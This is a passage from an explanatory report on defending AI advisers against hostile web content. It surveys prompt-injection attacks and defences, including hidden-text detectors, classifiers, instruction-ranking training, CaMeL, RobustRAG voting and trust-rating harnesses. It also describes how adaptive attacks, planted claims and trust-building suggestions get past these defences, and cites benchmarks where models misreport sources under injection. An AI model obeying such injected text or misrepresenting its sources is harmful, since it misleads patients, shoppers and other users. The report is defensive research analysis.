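How the adviser phrases its output also affects how closely people follow it. In the best-known experiment on this, which predates ChatGPT, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send medical help, or the police if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

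Without AI advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the men in the summaries differently by race or religion. Other participants received advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version on about 2,000 sentences that biased it towards advising a call to the police for Black or Muslim men. When this version told clinicians what to do, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. The effects on non-experts were similar (1.55 and 1.72).

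The disparities disappeared in another condition, where the model only flagged a risk of violence instead of giving an instruction. In MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam attributes this to an order leaving little room for doubt, while a description "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation". The table below shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model recommended calling them or flagged a risk of violence.

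| Participants and model | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Flags reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. Non-experts seem to have ignored flags from both models, since neither 1.18 nor 0.99 differs reliably from 1, the value that means no effect. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but not the biased model's, so they may have been more discerning, though the uncertainty ranges around 1.57 and 0.87 overlap. Descriptive flags may therefore protect people mainly by making them rely less on the model, much as the general warnings described earlier made language models reject more suggestions of every kind.

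A more selective aid flags the answers people should doubt. The adviser's own confidence is a poor guide, since models are overconfident in their corrupted answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used ratings from other models instead. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three models from different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

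The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed. It also put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations rather than into sources that all the models used. If the three rating models had searched the web and found the clinic's pages, they could have made the same mistake as the adviser and shown the patient a green light.

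## Screening text before the adviser reads it

People catch too few corrupted recommendations to be the only safeguard. Operators can also remove hostile text before the adviser reads it or make the adviser less likely to obey it. Most of these defences target instructions, so they work better against a hidden command on the clinic's page than against the clinic's invented trial.

### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

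Hidden text creates a mismatch between the characters stored in a file and an image of the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that looks for this mismatch in PDFs and web pages. The tool splits a document into blocks, such as paragraphs, and a small language model compares each block with ten phrases typical of hidden instructions. If part of a block resembles one of these phrases, the tool runs OCR on an image of that area of the page. It then reports any suspicious-looking words that do not appear in the image.

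The method does not depend on how the writer hid the text. Murray tried nine techniques, including white type, text beyond the edge of the page and a font with blank letters, and the tool caught them all. OCR can read very slightly off-white letters on white paper that a person would miss, so the tool blurs faint areas first.

PhantomLint also detected the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, mostly CVs and research papers. Murray had found most of these documents by searching the web for phrases like those on the tool's list, which makes the result less impressive. On 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML conference, the tool raised three alarms, all false (0.09%). The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either the writers had removed them before publication or the tool missed them.

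The low false-alarm rate would still be useful to an employer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 résumés contain hidden instructions, about the share the Duke University analysis found. If the tool caught them all and had the same false-alarm rate on résumés as on papers, it would raise 100 correct alarms and about nine false ones.

The tool is designed to let all visible text through. It would probably also miss a hidden sentence about an invented trial, because such a sentence does not resemble an instruction.

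### Flagging instructions and marking untrusted text

An injection classifier checks whether text, visible or hidden, looks like an attack. It is usually a small language model that developers have trained on harmless text and known attacks. It labels each incoming text safe or unsafe, and the software blocks the unsafe ones.

Marking leaves the text in place and is meant to change how the adviser treats it. Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks the input so that the model can distinguish untrusted text from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

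These defences looked strong in tests with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with attackers who could revise their text and had plenty of computing power. Some of the twelve guard against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The table shows results for defences against prompt injection.

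| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark text or repeat the request | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

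Fixed attacks had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against spotlighting and sandwiching, and in 2% against MetaSecAlign. The tests differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them.

Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notes, for example by presenting the attacker's goal as a step that company policy requires. A classifier strict enough to block these attacks would also block many genuine notes. The attack on another defence seemed to leave the model's task unchanged but redefined the task's terms, much as LEVER's most effective comments reinterpreted the criterion for a decision.

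The attackers had advantages that someone attacking the clinic would lack. In the classifier tests, for example, they saw the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people, many of whom had only limited feedback. In the scenarios used to compare the contestants with the automated attack, the contestants collectively beat every defence, while the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

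A later comparison in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack against each of several defences succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. A classifier might well have caught the crude commands in the court filings described earlier.

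### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the adviser itself to give some instructions priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express OpenAI's ranking (system, developer, user, tool) as a rule about which answers remain acceptable. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the highest rank. Then

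Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule would still let the model follow an instruction on the clinic's page to recommend the injections, because the patient asked which treatment is best and did not rule out the injections. The model also has to learn to use retrieved pages as information without following any instructions in them.

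Each training exercise contains a simple high-ranked instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, that a short program can check. A second model writes a lower-ranked message to make the first model break the instruction, tries it out and revises it. The first model earns a reward whenever the program confirms that it obeyed the high-ranked instruction. Because the attacker always works against the current version of the first model, the attacks get harder to resist as that model improves.

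A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing anything suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Without these requests, the model scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 for helpfulness on sensitive questions.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the training. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after, even though they made more attempts per task after training (52 on average, compared with 33). Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer lowered the rate to 7.1%. The tasks were of the same types as those used in training, so the result is weak evidence about medical or financial advice. An automated attacker that learned from its attempts against the trained model kept improving.

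How well a model resists an injected instruction depends partly on what the instruction asks for. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) put fixed instructions into emails, web pages and other material that 32 model configurations had to read. The table shows how often models resisted four kinds of instruction.

| Model | Disclose information | Take an unauthorised action | Misreport or omit content | Change the answer's format |
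|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 87.6% |
| GLM 5 | 90.8% | 91.8% | 56.8% | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.7% | 46.2% | 75.8% | 52.8% |
| Average of all 32 | 80.3% | 77.7% | 66.7% | 49.8% |

On average, models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at reporting content faithfully, though the reverse was true of Grok 4.20. The instruction most relevant to an adviser told the model to misrepresent what a source said, and models resisted it only 45.4% of the time. An operator who tests an adviser only for leaked data and unauthorised actions could therefore overestimate how faithfully it reports its sources.

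A detailed warning about injected instructions raised Grok 4.20's overall resistance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%. The attacks were all fixed in advance, so even Claude's perfect score does not show how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

### A stronger attacker

By autumn 2026, attacks written for a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether better attackers could still succeed. They ran sixteen copies of a model in eight pairs, which shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

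The attacker's goal in each of the 100 scenarios was an action unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. A model cannot resist attacks with harmless goals just by recognising harmful actions. In this respect the test resembles an attack on an adviser, since an order to recommend a respectable-looking clinic also appears harmless. The attacker in the table is Gemini 4 Argon.

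| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Argon resisted far better than the other models, so progress in training is real. But its 87% result partly reflects the limit on attempts, and it did even better against weaker attackers, resisting 150 attempts in almost every scenario when the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator who tests an adviser against this year's attackers may therefore learn little about how well it will resist stronger ones next year.

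Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that Google normally runs around its models. In a separate test with the filters on, a different attacker with only 25 attempts beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. The goals and the number of attempts also differed, so the test doesn't show that the filters alone caused the low rate. Kurakin and colleagues still recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model's training.

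### Separating the plan from the material

If training cannot guarantee that a model ignores an instruction, the surrounding software can limit what the instruction achieves. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which does this with two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose the patient asks the adviser to compare treatments and email the comparison to a doctor. A planning model receives this request but none of the web pages, and writes a short program that searches, extracts the evidence, drafts the comparison and sends it. A separate reading model processes the pages but cannot take any action. The software stores the reading model's answers as variables, which the planning model can use in the program but cannot read. Each variable carries a tag recording the source of its contents and who may see them, and ordinary code checks these tags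 before every action.

If the clinic's page contains a command to email the patient's records to the clinic, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that in tests with a small Llama model, this kind of separation stopped all 210 attempts to steal a secret, although attacks still got past other defences. However, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which a system completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL.

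Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, a related defence that checks each action against a set of rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 45% to 27%, and they used a small model and only one adaptive attack.

CaMeL protects the patient's records but not the comparison. The reading model drafts the comparison after processing the clinic's page, so the clinic may be able to change its content. Nikolaou and colleagues write that an injection "can only alter the value bound to a variable". In software that pays bills, that value might be an account number, which a rule can check, but in an adviser it is the advice, which is harder to check with a rule.

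CaMeL's designers knew about this gap and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, explicitly excluded attacks whose only result is text, such as a document that produces a misleading summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the CaMeL paper, gives the example of an assistant that emails a user's schedule to their boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot change who receives the email, but it can rewrite the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL does not inspect the final output, so a summary could pass a hidden instruction on to a person, who might carry it out. CaMeL also trusts the user's own message, so it would not have stopped the browser attack that made models recommend thalidomide.

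Formal proofs in this field usually concern actions or leaks as well. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) calls a system secure if an attack reveals nothing that the system would not also reveal with a model that never obeys untrusted text. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets this standard if it permanently withdraws every tool a prompt injection could use before the model first reads untrusted text. By that definition, an adviser can be secure even if it follows the clinic's orders and praises the clinic's injections to the patient, because the clinic learns nothing.

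Checking the answer works when software can search for something specific. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups for protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed, but an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A corrupted recommendation contains no secret for such a program to find, and may be worded exactly like an uncorrupted one.

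Reading each document separately can still limit how much one document affects the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate copy of the model read each résumé and return only scores or fixed details, such as years of experience, which software then uses to rank the candidates. A hidden instruction in one résumé could then inflate that candidate's score but not lower anyone else's. Likewise, the clinic could exaggerate the benefits of its injections but could not make the adviser misread the hospital's page on exercise.

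### Claims and arguments get through

Suppose the clinic deletes every command and describes its invented trial in visible text. The picture of the page matches the extracted text, and a classifier finds no instruction to flag. The ranking rule does not apply either, because a claim about a trial is not an instruction. In CaMeL, the reading model extracts the trial's results as the program specifies. All four safeguards can work as intended while the adviser recommends the injections based on a trial that never took place.

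SearchGEO tested six attacks on thirteen models, running each attack the same number of times. Hidden instructions accounted for about 2 of roughly 460 successes, so blocking them perfectly would have prevented fewer than 1%. Removing all hidden text, including hidden false facts, would have prevented about 3%. Hidden instructions probably did so badly partly because developers had already trained the models to ignore them, so their low success rate is no reason to abandon that training. But nearly all the other successes came from visible pages, and SearchGEO's warning prompt was unreliable against those.

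*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) also distinguishes commands from content in attacks on models that judge other models' answers, and proposes different countermeasures for each.

Arguments like LEVER's are even harder to screen out, because a filter that looked for one-sided persuasion would also block a surgeon's letter explaining why this particular patient should not have the injections.

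## Combining evidence so that hostile text has limited influence

An adviser can also read hostile text but limit how far any one writer can move its answer. The adviser doesn't have to recognise an attack to do this, so the limit can help against invented trials and one-sided arguments as well as commands. But the limit also applies to honest writers, so every such method loses some of the information they provide.

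### One page, one vote

A model given ten search results normally reads them all together, so a sentence on one page can change how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question ten times, reading one page each time, so a hostile page can corrupt only one of the ten answers. Software then combines the answers.

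If the question is multiple-choice, the software can take a vote. Suppose eight of the ten pages support answer A and two support B. Each time an attacker replaces a page that supports A with one that supports B, A loses a vote and B gains one.

| Pages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

A still wins if the attacker replaces two pages, but replacing three can produce a tie. In general, A is guaranteed to win if its lead among the untouched pages is larger than the number of hostile pages. After two replacements that lead is 6 − 2 = 4, which is more than two. After three it is 5 − 2 = 3, which is not more than three. The rule doesn't depend on what the hostile pages contain, so it holds even against an adaptive attacker.

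Written answers are harder to count, since two answers can mean the same thing in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without the pages. In the standard setting for short answers, when all ten pages contribute, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two answers. One hostile page therefore can't introduce a new name into the final answer, but the clinic's two pages could.

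Another version combines the answers while the model is writing them. At each step, the software adds up the ten sets of next-token probabilities and picks the token with the highest total if its lead over the second-highest is large enough. Otherwise it picks the token that the model would produce without reading any page.

With one hostile page in ten, Xiang and colleagues could prove that Mistral-7B using RobustRAG would answer 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly, whatever that page contained. For short written answers, the proven figure was 38%. The proof doesn't cover the remaining answers, which may or may not be vulnerable. In tests, actual attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against ordinary reading and at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. The models tested were small and are now old, but the voting rule does not depend on the model.

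### When hostile pages form the majority

Counting pages cannot protect an adviser once most of the useful pages are hostile. Suppose six pages support A and four support B. If the six are hostile, the right answer is B, and if the four are hostile, it is A. The adviser reads the same ten pages in both cases, so a rule that uses only the pages must be wrong in one of them. The adviser needs other information, such as who wrote the pages or what the model learned in training. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the proven accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten pages were hostile.

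An attacker may need far fewer than five pages, because RobustRAG lets the model answer "I don't know" when a page doesn't address the question, and doesn't count that answer as a vote. If the patient asks about the clinic's own brand of injection, the eight honest pages don't address the question, so the clinic's answer wins by two votes to none.

Attackers also benefit when honest sources disagree. If seven honest pages each recommend a different pension fund and three hostile pages all recommend an eighth, the eighth wins with three votes, although most of the pages are honest. Voting therefore works better for questions with one well-documented answer than for the open-ended choices that people often bring to an adviser.

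### What voting discards

Voting reduced accuracy only slightly on short factual questions. Without any attack, Mistral-7B answered 71% of the news questions correctly with the keyword method and 69% with ordinary reading. On short biographies, the keyword method lowered the model's average score, given by an automated judge, from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. A keyword for a biography had to appear in at least four of the ten answers, so a fact that appeared on only three pages was lost. Combining the answers token by token lowered the score less, to 71.2 in the more accurate setting.

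A rule that discards a false claim made by only one page will also discard a true one. If only the clinic's page lists the patients who should not have its injections, the final answer will omit that list. When the model reads each page separately, it also can't connect facts from different pages, such as a drug named in one and a warning about that drug in another. Reading the pages in groups of three allows some of these connections, but one hostile page can then corrupt the answer for its whole group, which weakens the guarantee.

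*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep more of the honest information. It also begins with a separate answer from each page. A small model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The software finds the largest set of pages whose answers do not conflict, and the adviser reads those pages together in full. If two sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked search results.

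The table gives scores out of 100 for biographies that GPT-4o-mini wrote from ten pages. In the attacked cases, one of the ten pages contained an injected instruction.

| Method | No attack | Hostile page ranked first | Hostile page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

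ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing here when there was no attack, because the adviser still read whole pages. But it can exclude honest pages when they disagree with one another. If six pages recommend exercise and two recommend surgery for severe cases, the adviser may never read the two about surgery, and the patient will not learn that the sources disagreed. In the pension example, the seven honest pages all contradict one another, so the largest consistent set is the three hostile pages.

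The guarantee for this method also has strict conditions. It holds only if at most a fifth of the pages are hostile, the number of pages is "large enough", and the comparison model's error rate stays below a limit. With eight honest pages, that model must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than one in sixteen pairs of honest answers. The model Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test. Not all of its errors are false contradictions, so it may meet the condition, but only by a small margin.

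Researchers disagree about whether to use search rank to break ties. Shen and colleagues argue that high positions are hard to capture because search engine developers have spent two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refused to rely on rank because attackers can influence it. The better choice probably depends on the subject, because a new page about steroid injections has to outrank hospitals' pages, while one about the clinic's own brand has hardly any competition.

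Reading more pages makes it harder for an attacker to reach a majority, but comparing every possible set of pages soon becomes too slow. For 50 pages, Shen and colleagues instead drew twenty small samples that favoured higher-ranked pages, and looked for agreement among the twenty answers. Accuracy held up fairly well with up to 40% of the pages hostile, but the hostile pages were ranked lowest, so the sampling rarely picked them. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also samples small groups, taking three texts at a time from eight, and merges them as embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. In its standard test, only one of the eight texts is poisoned.

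### Deciding again without the outsiders' text

Voting limits each page's influence. The Provenance Gate, which Wang and colleagues propose as a defence against LEVER, removes all influence from unauthorised writers by having the model decide again without their text.

Suppose a hospital uses an adviser to decide whether patients qualify for a steroid injection. The record is a doctor's referral. The radiology department may add facts to the case, so its entries are authorised, but comments from the private clinic are not. The gate works with three decisions:

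- d_b, based on the record before anyone added to it
- d_n, based on the record and all the added text
- d_T, based on the record and the authorised entries only

The gate returns d_T. If d_n differs from d_T, only the clinic's comments can have caused the difference, so the gate holds the change and reports it.

Computing d_T every time can reveal influence that checking only for a changed decision would miss. Suppose a new scan shows that the patient should not have the injection, but the clinic's comments persuade the model to approve it anyway. The decision is "yes" both before and after the new text arrives, but computing d_T reveals that the clinic's comments cancelled out the scan. Computing d_T takes at most one extra query.

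The gate also has the model check whether any added entry changes the decision rule and not just the facts. A person reviews the case if an authorised entry seems to have changed the decision by changing that rule, or if the trusted answer falls exactly on the boundary between two decisions.

Outsiders cannot change the gate's output. The gate computes it from d_b, d_T and the answer to the question about rules, none of which involves the unauthorised text, so two cases that differ only in that text must produce the same output. An adaptive attacker can still change d_n, but the only effect is to trigger a report.

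The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same input, and that the software labels every entry correctly. If the clinic can insert a sentence into the referral itself, the gate will treat that sentence as trusted. The proof also does not guarantee accuracy, so if the model misjudges the referral and the scan, the gate returns the mistaken decision.

In tests, the gate stopped all 75 attacks that had changed Jev's decisions, while four defences based on prompts or markers stopped between 41% and 57%. The perfect score follows from the design, because the attacks contained no authorised entries and targeted cases that Jev had first decided correctly. The gate only had to keep the original decision or, in one borderline case, refer it to a person. The results for legitimate updates are more informative because the gate could have failed there. It held none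 of the authorised changes in a set of 18 test records with Jev, but wrongly held 45.5% of them with the smallest model.

The gate blocks all information from unauthorised writers, so it holds back comments that point out genuine errors as well as misleading ones. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing the theory of cheap talk, but the gate ignores every unauthorised writer, including those who want the patient to do well. The researchers suggest sending useful comments through an authorised reviewer, which preserves the information if somebody has time to read them.

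An adviser that relies on the open web has little trusted material to use without it. For the patient with the painful knee, that material might be a question, a scan report and a doctor's letter. Without the ten web pages, the adviser must rely on what the model learned in training, which could be out of date and won't include a new treatment. The problem is worse for a résumé, because removing the applicant's text leaves nothing to assess.

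An operator could vouch for a list of sources, such as national guidelines and a medicines regulator. The adviser would then answer once from those sources and once from everything it found, and tell the patient if the two answers differed. This would protect the patient only to the extent that the listed sources were reliable, and the software would have to reduce each written answer to a definite choice before comparing the two, as Wang and colleagues note.

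### Rating a suggestion without its argument

An adviser could adjust its trust in each source, a middle course between counting every page equally and ignoring all outsiders. Robinson and colleagues do this with their vigilance harness, software that asks a model three separate questions whenever a suggestion arrives. One copy of the model reads the suggestion and reports only the recommended action. A second rates that action without seeing the argument for it. A third chooses an action without seeing the suggestion at all.

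The rating, v, uses the earlier scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). The harness treats it as evidence about the source's motives. It takes b as the likelihood of such a rating if the source is benevolent and 1 − b as the likelihood if the source is malicious, where

b = (1 + v) / 2.

Let λ be the harness's current trust in the source, from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability that the source is benevolent:

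p = bλ / (bλ + (1 − b)(1 − λ)).

The harness then moves its trust part of the way towards p:

λ_new = λ + α × |v| × (p − λ).

α sets the size of the step, and |v| makes the step larger when the rating is more extreme. Finally, the harness picks the action a with the highest value of

τ × own(a) + λ_new × suggested(a).

Here own(a) is 1 if a is the action the model chose by itself and 0 otherwise, and suggested(a) is 1 if a is the suggested action and 0 otherwise. τ (tau) is an estimate of the model's own skill at the task. If the two actions differ, the harness follows the suggestion only when trust in the source exceeds τ.

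Suppose trust starts at 0.5, α is 0.5 and the model's own skill is 0.7. The first two rows show alternative first suggestions, and the last row continues from the good one.

| Suggestion | Trust before | p | Trust after | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated −0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 | No |
| Rated +0.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | No |
| A second one rated +0.8 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.77 | Yes |

When trust starts at 0.5, the equations simplify to a new trust of 0.5 + 0.25v² for a positive rating v. In this example, a first suggestion therefore needs a rating above about 0.89 to be followed. The new trust can't exceed 0.75, so a model with a skill above 0.75 would never follow a first suggestion that conflicted with its own choice, however good it was.

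In the shopping, browsing and code-review tests, the harness raised success under malicious suggestions by 36.4 percentage points, while the warning prompt described earlier raised it by 18.1. Under helpful suggestions, success fell by 17.2 points with the harness and 15.6 with the warning. If all errors do equal harm, the harness is worth using when more than 32% of suggestions are malicious, compared with 46% for the warning. If one suggestion in twenty is malicious, the harness helps overall only if following a bad suggestion does at least about nine times as much harm as missing a good one.

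These averages suggest that the harness mostly made the models ignore suggestions. The models solved 71.2% of the tasks when working alone. With the harness, they solved 66.9% when the suggestions were malicious and 73.9% when they were helpful. Deleting every suggestion would have worked about as well, without the extra queries.

But the result depends heavily on τ. Robinson and colleagues set it to each model's measured skill in their main test and also tried fixed values. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when τ is the measured skill and when it is fixed at 0.5.

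| Task | Suggestions | No defence | Harness, measured skill | Harness, skill set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | Malicious | 22 | 67 | 58 |
| Online purchases | Helpful | 92 | 72 | 93 |
| Code changes | Malicious | 41 | 63 | 55 |
| Code changes | Helpful | 98 | 83 | 100 |
| Web navigation | Malicious | 29 | 71 | 46 |
| Web navigation | Helpful | 83 | 67 | 33 |

At 0.5, the harness follows a first suggestion whenever the model rates it above zero. For purchases and code, this setting kept the full benefit of helpful suggestions and prevented much of the harm from malicious ones. Vigilance should achieve both, but a plain warning did not. The setting failed in web navigation, where the models rated even helpful steps at only 0.05 on average, perhaps because every link in that test looked dangerous. The tests included only ten tasks each for purchases and code and four for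 navigation, so an operator would need to confirm the advantage on new tasks.

With τ set too low, at 0.2, the models solved only 1.4% of tasks under malicious suggestions. Under the equations, one suggestion can lower trust from 0.5 to no less than 0.25, which is still above 0.2, so the harness follows a first suggestion even if the model gives it the worst possible rating.

The harness is also limited by the accuracy of the model's ratings. In the Sokoban puzzles, where the models were worse at recognising harmful moves, the simple warning gave better protection than the harness.

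An attacker could exploit the way trust builds up by making good suggestions before a harmful one. After the two good suggestions in the example, trust is 0.77. If the next suggestion is harmful and the model rates it −0.8, trust drops to about 0.57 and the harness rejects the suggestion. But if the model rates it −0.32, the average for malicious suggestions about code, trust falls only to 0.75, and the harness follows the suggestion even though the model rated it as harmful. Robinson and colleagues did not test this, because each source in their experiments was either always helpful or always malicious.

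For advice, the most important loss is the reasoning behind a suggestion. Suppose a surgeon's letter says that the patient should avoid the injections because of an earlier infection in the knee. The harness passes only the recommended action to the copy of the model that rates it, so that copy can't take the infection into account unless it also appears elsewhere in the patient's record. Withholding the argument for an action protects the model from the clinic's rhetoric, but it also hides facts that could make an unusual recommendation correct.

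### Training a model to ignore repetition

The harness rates one suggestion at a time and does not correct for claims that seem stronger because they are repeated. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse a model's preference between sources, then trained a model to answer as if each table appeared only once.

The training uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" never changes, and the "student" learns from it. The teacher reads two conflicting tables and assigns a probability to each answer. The student reads the same tables, both in their original form and with one of them repeated. The training minimises

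L = 0.2 × D(teacher on original, student on original) + 0.8 × D(teacher on original, student on repeated)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources. The larger second term penalises the student whenever a repeated table changes its answer.

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, which were not in the training data. When a government table competed with an unsourced one, repetition shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points before training and 9.55 points after, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the competing table came from social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

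The trained model also received a prompt that told it to consider the sources, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment tested only one small model, with exact copies of tables. Deleting the duplicates would have solved the problem in this test, as the researchers acknowledge, although on the real web duplicates are harder to find and the best way to remove them depends on who published them. The clinic would probably not publish exact copies, since it can describe its invented trial in different words on each page. Nobody has shown that this training would help against that.

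### Counting each claim once

In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that adding generic praise to a product's reviews could move the product up a model's ranking, even though the praise contained no information about the product. They then built a defence for shopping advisers, also called ANTIDOTE, that is designed to recognise a repeated claim even when the wording changes.

A module called Sieve processes the reviews before the adviser ranks the products. A language model breaks each review into claims about concrete features, such as "the battery lasts two days", and drops general praise. It then matches claims that mean the same thing and marks each as positive or negative. The resulting profile records whether each claim appears, not how often, so a hundred reviews that make the same claim about the battery in different words count the same as one.

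To test Sieve, Hou and colleagues took the product the adviser had ranked last and added invented claims about its features to some of its reviews. The table shows how many places the product rose when GPT-5.5 did the ranking.

| Share of reviews with invented claims | No defence | Warning prompt | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 25 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 37 | 14 |

Sieve removed most of the benefit of adding more false reviews. Raising their share from 20% to 100% moved the attacker's product up another 27 places without a defence, but only 4 with Sieve. Sieve did little against the first false claims, which still lifted the product by 10 places, because it never checks whether a claim is true. It worked better against empty praise. When praise was added to every review, the product rose by only 2 places under the full system, and by 13 when the researchers turned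 off the step that merges matching claims.

The full system also searches several times, choosing queries that bring up products with less common features. This gives the adviser more alternatives to compare, though Hou and colleagues warn that the extra results may be unreliable too. In one test, Sieve alone raised the tokens processed per recommendation from about 87,000 to 150,000 and the response time from 20 to 23 seconds.

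According to an automated judge, Sieve slightly improved recommendations when nobody was attacking, so the average shopper may lose little. But the loss could be serious when it matters how many reviewers make the same claim. If 300 buyers report that a phone's battery fails within a year and one planted review claims that it lasts, the profile contains one negative and one positive entry, so the attacker needs only one review, rather than hundreds, to balance the honest ones.

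Several independent reports should count for more than one, as the earlier calculation with three writers showed, but a profile that ignores the number of reports can't give them that weight. Counting each claim once per verified buyer would preserve the 300 complaints and still keep one person from gaining influence by posting the same claim a hundred times. A shop can check its reviews against its sales records, but an adviser comparing treatments on the open web can seldom tell whether ten favorable patient reports came from ten different people.

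## Human checks and official rules for using advisers

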